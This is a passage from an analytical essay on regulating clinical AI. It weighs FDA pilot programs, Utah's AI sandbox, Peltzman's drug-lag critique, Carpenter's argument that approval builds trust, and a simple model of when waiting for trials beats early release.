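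The legal basis is weaker than that of accelerated approval, which Congress wrote into statute. The law still requires premarket review of many of these devices, and FDA is only promising not to enforce it. Since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have rarely second-guessed an agency that declines to pursue a particular violation. The decision left more room to challenge a general policy of not enforcing a law. An arrangement with a few dozen selected companies falls between the two. Companies also can't be sure that FDA's next leaders will keep the promise.

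The rules that FDA may choose not to enforce include those on informed consent and ethics board review. There is a practical case for this, since full research procedures could be a heavy burden for the maker of an app that reminds people to take their blood pressure. But Congress first required consent for experimental drugs because of disasters like thalidomide. At a minimum, a company in the pilot should have to tell patients that FDA hasn't authorised the device for this use.

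The data may also be hard to interpret. On its page, FDA asks companies to propose performance goals and a statistical plan, but doesn't ask for a comparison group. Suppose people in a clinic have an average systolic blood pressure of 140, and a third of the variation between single readings is chance. Those who join because their reading was 160 will average about 153 the next time, even if nobody treats them. Without a comparison group, a company could attribute that seven-point fall to an app that had no effect.

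It is also unclear what happens to a device if the results are poor or the company never applies. FDA intends to discuss a timeline with each company but hasn't published a common deadline. The agency could act more easily than in the Makena case, because it would have no approval to withdraw and could start enforcing the law again. But enforcement would be harder once thousands of patients and their clinics relied on the device.

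### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this shift, and the idea has some merit. Penda's staff learned only from live use that clinical officers were leaving red warnings unresolved. Testing on old records could not have revealed this.

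But monitoring can make up for missing evidence only about harms that it can detect. If an AI sets insulin doses, a patient's next blood sugar readings will reveal a bad dose within hours or days, and a clinician can correct it. Releasing that tool before the evidence is complete is reasonable if it starts with few patients and tight limits on each dose. Early release is a poor choice for an AI that detects cancer, because a missed cancer gives no such early warning, and even good monitoring would mostly show how many people had been harmed long after the mistakes were made.

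Accelerated approval was also justified because the first patients were dying and had few other options. Most clinical AI lacks that justification. Someone with acne or an expired prescription can usually get treatment another way, though perhaps slowly or at greater expense. Companies offering AI for such problems should have to either provide more evidence of safety before they reduce supervision or keep the possible harm very small.

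Experience with drugs also suggests that the study has to begin before the release. Makena's maker struggled to recruit Americans once their doctors could prescribe the drug, and a company whose AI is already available everywhere would have the same trouble finding a comparison group. While places are limited, a state could assign them by lottery and follow the people who miss out. Suppose 20% of patients with ordinary renewals run out of their medicine, and Doctronic hopes to cut this to 15%. A trial would need about 900 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. The 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases would be more than enough for the AI group. The trial could not rule out rare injuries, but it would show whether patients get any benefit for the risk they take.

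Release should also end automatically unless the company produces the evidence. With drugs, FDA has to prove its case for withdrawal while sales continue. An expiry date gives the company a reason to produce the evidence on time. Germany does this for health apps. Since 2020, its public insurers have covered some apps for a trial period of one year, or two at most, and an app is removed from the list of covered apps if its maker hasn't shown a benefit by then. Expiry can hurt patients who depend on a product, so the company should have to arrange their care before that date.

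Utah already limits each pilot agreement to 12 months, with at most two extensions, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end a pilot at any time for any reason. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

However, Utah may legislate before the results are in. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the office posted on 24 November for the legislature's 2027 session. Legislators normally finish their session in March, while Nolla's pilot runs until October. The draft would create a category for AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review", which it defines as a licensed provider evaluating the output for the particular patient before it takes effect. The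 later stages of both pilots have no such review. The office has invited comments and may change the draft.

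## Is approval before use worth the delay?

While a clinical AI product is in a trial, most patients have to do without it. Since the 1970s some economists have argued that this kind of delay, in the case of drugs, causes more deaths than it prevents. Much of their evidence has turned out to be weak, but patients do lose something by waiting, and how much they lose depends on the product.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

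In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attack on the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs work. He found that American companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman used the growth in demand for drugs to estimate how many new ones would have appeared without the law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one.

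This would matter less if the missing drugs were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been misleading doctors, the doctors would eventually notice and prescribe less. He compared demand for new drugs soon after their introduction with demand four years later, and found little difference either before or after 1962. He inferred that few ineffective drugs had been on sale before 1962. Seidman's 1977 account of the dispute, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives Peltzman's totals. Consumers saved about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs. They lost $300–400 million a year from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was $250–350 million a year.

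Critics also argue that regulators are biased towards delay. The families of people killed by a drug FDA approved can testify to Congress, but people who die for lack of a drug FDA held back may never have heard of it. Seidman quotes an FDA commissioner of the 1970s who could not find any congressional hearing into the agency's failure to approve a drug.

*Quotations*, a collection on a website critical of FDA, includes a 1985 estimate by Dale Gieringer that approval delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. Gieringer estimated that FDA's stricter rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties compared with rules abroad. He urged caution about the numbers, and the high end of his range for deaths is nearly six times the low end.

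### Problems with the evidence

FDA pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and said that the number of important ones had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that his model allowed for the earlier decline and that FDA's idea of an important drug was subjective. The number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness, but the drop was larger in the United States. The law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but by less than a simple comparison of the years before and after suggests.

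Peltzman's test of quality is weaker because it works only if doctors can tell which drugs fail. Most people with a cold recover within ten days, so a useless cold remedy appears to work for nearly everyone and can sell well for decades. The FDA's review of older drugs found many that had sold for years without good evidence that they worked.

At a Senate hearing in 1973, senators pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans were missing. He mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, but said that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, then compared, drug by drug, what was introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971. He concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from FDA's caution. FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972,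 and staff told Seidman that one very suspicious official was largely responsible. In 1974 the head of FDA's drug bureau withdrew the bureau's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing.

Practolol shows how hard it is to add up the effects of such a delay. It is a beta-blocker, a class of drugs that later trials showed could save lives after a heart attack. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Trials before sale would probably have missed this harm, so the FDA's slowness, rather than better testing, protected Americans from it.

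The lag between countries has since reversed. According to CenterWatch, fewer than 10% of new drugs reached the American market first in the 1980s, while more than two thirds now win approval there first. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Reviews New Drug Applications Faster than European, Canadian Regulators* (2012) gives median review times of 322 days in the United States, 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. The gap is larger for cancer drugs. Imperial College London's *New study shows 95% of new cancer drugs are approved in the US before Europe* reports median review times of 200 days at FDA and 426 at its European counterpart. Companies also tend to apply in the United States first, which delays a drug elsewhere however fast the other regulators are. The Brown University School of Public Health (2026) describes complaints that foreign regulators are slower than FDA.

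The United States sped up its reviews while still requiring proof of effectiveness, so that requirement can't have been the main reason they were slow. But this only partly answers Peltzman, who was more concerned about the cost of the trials themselves.

### Approval can create a market

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, argues that approval can increase a product's use. In a 2021 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Daniel Carpenter on Smart Regulation (Ep. 121)*, he points out that a car buyer soon learns whether the car runs, but a patient who recovers after taking a drug can't tell whether the drug was the cause. Buyers of products like drugs have to rely on what they believe about them. A company that could sell without approval might find it cheaper to advertise than to run a trial.

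Suppose ten sepsis tools are on sale and three work, but hospitals can't tell which. A tool that works is worth $200,000 a year to a hospital, and each tool costs $100,000. A tool picked at random is worth $60,000 on average, so a sensible hospital buys none, and the makers of the three good tools lose sales. If a regulator admits only tools that pass a trial, and nine in ten of those work, an approved tool is worth $180,000 on average and hospitals will buy.

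*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show that requiring approval can enlarge a market even if it barely improves the products on sale. In the model, a company must run experiments to satisfy a regulator whose standards are higher than the company's own. The results make users less uncertain about the products, so they use more of them and switch to better ones more readily. The model leaves out many of the costs of regulation, so it doesn't show that approval is worth having.

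Carpenter's real examples support the same conclusion but don't prove it. After FDA approved a drug for a muscle-wasting disease over the objections of its advisers, some insurers refused to pay for it. In the summer of 2020, when FDA seemed to be under political pressure to approve covid treatments, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in polls. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that Britain had approved vaccines faster and had little trouble persuading people to take them. Carpenter agreed that FDA had probably been too slow to allow covid tests.

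Evidence from medical devices gives some support to testing before sale. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town used the difference between American and European testing rules to study heart stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. They estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance between learning more about a stent and delaying its use, and that Europe would gain from more testing.

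However, demand for clinical AI is already strong. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without independent evidence, which suggests that many buyers trust the seller. Approval might therefore help more by directing buyers' trust towards the tools that deserve it than by creating more trust.

### User fees and industry influence

Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Lagging Indicators* reports that in 1992 Congress let FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, partly because of worries about the drug lag. FDA hired more reviewers and agreed to deadlines. Since 1997 the deadlines have been ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics said from the start that the fees would make FDA too dependent on the companies it regulates, and the fees now cover about two thirds of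 its spending on human drugs.

Carpenter studied whether the deadlines made reviewers rush. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs that FDA approved shortly before a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of other drugs. That is about 13 drugs, compared with about four at the 5% rate. FDA had found mistakes in his first version, and he said FDA's records contained mistakes too. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety* later argued that a follow-up study by Carpenter and others still had data errors and ignored other obvious explanations.

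If Carpenter is right, the deadlines are more to blame than the fees. A company pays the fee whatever FDA decides, but a reviewer with a week left may approve a drug that needed another month of review. Fees can still give companies influence in other ways. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objects in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay the fees.

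Device makers have paid similar fees since 2002. If FDA demanded more evidence about clinical AI without hiring more reviewers, products would wait longer for review, so FDA would need money for more staff. Tax funding would be safer for FDA's independence than fees, but Congress may not provide enough.

### When is waiting better?

Suppose hospitals would use a tool for five years, and a trial would take up the first year. The tool has a probability p of helping patients, with a benefit of b a year. Otherwise it harms them, with a harm of h a year in the same units, such as lives.

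If hospitals start at once and nobody notices any harm, the expected result is 5pb − 5(1 − p)h. If they wait for a trial that always gives the right answer, they use the tool for four years and only if it helps, so the expected result is 4pb. Waiting is better when:

5(1 − p)h > pb

If good monitoring would remove a harmful tool after one year, using the tool immediately risks only one year of harm, and waiting is better when (1 − p)h > pb.

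| Chance that the tool helps | Waiting is better if harm goes unnoticed and | Waiting is better if monitoring works and |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | h is more than a fifth of b | h is more than b |
| 90% | h is more than 1.8 times b | h is more than 9 times b |

For example, a sepsis tool might save ten lives a year or cost five, with equal probability. The model gives the following results over five years:

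| Policy | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Start everywhere, harm unnoticed | 12.5 |
| Wait for the trial | 20 |
| Start in a random half of hospitals, then follow the result | 21.25 |
| Start everywhere, remove a harmful tool after one year | 22.5 |

Starting everywhere with good monitoring does best here, but it is also the hardest to achieve. Without a comparison group, hospitals may not be able to tell within a year that a sepsis tool is causing deaths. Starting in half of the hospitals does almost as well and provides that comparison group.

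The model assumes that the trial is perfect, costs nothing and neither helps nor harms its participants, and that the tool and its yearly effect never change. If the trial wrongly rejected one good tool in five but never passed a harmful one, waiting would be better at p = 0.5 only when h exceeded 0.36b, instead of 0.2b. If a perfect trial took three years instead of one, h would have to exceed 0.6b. If makers replace a tool every two years, a three-year trial has no benefit unless the result also applies to the tool's successors.

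The model also leaves out tools that do nothing, which may be the most common kind of failure. Such a tool does harm only through the money and staff time it uses. This favours releasing cheap tools early if they interrupt nobody, but not an alarm that takes nurses away from other patients.

The argument that regulators fear visible harm also applies less to AI. Thalidomide's injuries were obvious, but an AI's mistakes are often hard to tell from a doctor's. If the harm and the benefit lost to delay are both hard to see, regulators have less reason to be too cautious, but companies and hospitals also have less reason to be careful.

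### What happens to patients in the meantime

The benefit b is the improvement over the care patients would otherwise get, so it varies by place. Faster eye screening is worth more in the Thai clinics, where results used to take weeks, than in a city where an eye doctor is available the same day.

Delay can lead to deaths. The young adult who died in the comparison group of Penda's study did not have the AI's warnings, though the warnings might not have changed the outcome. But nobody knew then whether the tool helped patients, and the later trial did not show that it did.

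People may also turn to something worse while they wait. If FDA held back a symptom checker for another year of trials, many of its would-be users would instead ask a general chatbot whose medical advice no regulator had reviewed. Strict rules for medical products can therefore push patients towards products the rules don't cover. This is a reason to review the symptom checker quickly, but also not to leave chatbots unregulated.

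### Who would pay for the trials?

The 27,000-patient mortality trial described earlier would cost $5.4 million if using routine records kept the cost to $200 a patient. To recover this, a company would have to charge 54 cents per patient if its tool went on to serve ten million patients, but $108 if it served only 50,000.

FDA's fees are a smaller obstacle. In fiscal year 2025 it charged about $24,000 to review a 510(k) application and $541,000 for a premarket approval application, and small businesses paid a quarter of that. But Carpenter argues that even a completely fair regulator can make quicker decisions for older and larger firms because it knows more about them.

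Drug companies recover the cost of trials through patents and a period without competition. A company that pays for a trial of a new kind of AI gets less protection, because rivals can use its product as a predicate and go through 510(k). FDA can limit this advantage for rivals by requiring every later product of that type to have its own clinical study, as it did for software like IDx-DR. That is fairer to the first company and safer for patients, but it adds to the total cost.

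Governments and insurers have good reason to share the cost of testing, since they would otherwise pay for tools that don't work. Public money would be most useful for testing tools that hospitals build themselves, which have no company to fund the tests, and for comparing rival products, which few companies would volunteer to do.

### Four conditions for approval

Approval works for drugs partly because of features that not all products share. A regulator needs a product it can define, a firm it can hold responsible, an outcome it can measure and the power to refuse. Clinical AI products differ in how many of these conditions they meet:

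| | Defined product | Responsible firm | Measurable outcome | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Yes | The maker | Yes | FDA |
| Sepsis model built by a hospital | Until someone retrains it | The hospital | Yes, though treatment can hide errors | In practice, only the hospital |
| Assistant built on a supplier's model | For a fixed version and set of uses | Maker and supplier share control | Yes, but may need a huge trial | A regulator, if the law treats it as a device |
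| General chatbot | No | The developer, which makes no medical claims | Only for chosen uses | Nobody, unless it becomes a device |

AI Now concludes that FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the foundation models inside them, because nobody can list everything people will do with a foundation model. *Certified Safe* (2024) nevertheless proposes government approval for the most powerful general models, before training and again before release, modeled on US aircraft certification. The proposal is meant to prevent disasters such as AI-assisted biological attacks, so a certified model could still be bad at medicine. The paper also concedes that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements, and cites Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on this difficulty.

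When one company supplies the model, another builds the product and a hospital chooses the settings, no one firm is clearly responsible for a mistake, and each can blame the others. AI Now wants the law to require documentation of foundation models, whereas FDA's proposed files on them would be voluntary. AI Now also mentions a British approach in which each company has to pass on a list of the risks it could not assess. A hospital could use that list to see what it still had to test. AI Now adds that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. For example, a patient may not know that an AI has ranked them as low-risk, so they may have no chance to refuse it as they could refuse a pill.

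Medicine has an advantage over most other fields that use AI because doctors and regulators already agree on many outcomes worth counting, such as deaths and strokes. AI Now complains that AI policy has focused on risk and neglected whether products work. Drug law had the same flaw until 1962. The main obstacles to testing clinical AI are the number of patients needed and the reluctance of companies that sell general-purpose products to make testable claims.

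Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's history of FDA, notes that few federal agencies can keep a product off the market until they approve it. AI Now considers this power the main source of FDA's strength, because companies cooperate when they need its approval, and FDA has much less control once a drug is on sale. Much clinical AI can go on the market without such approval.

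Insurers provide a second check on drugs because they can decline to cover one that FDA should not have approved. They have less control over AI, which hospitals often buy from their general budgets without billing separately. For software that FDA does not regulate, the hospital's decision to buy may be the only point at which anyone can demand evidence. People who use a chatbot at home do not have that protection.
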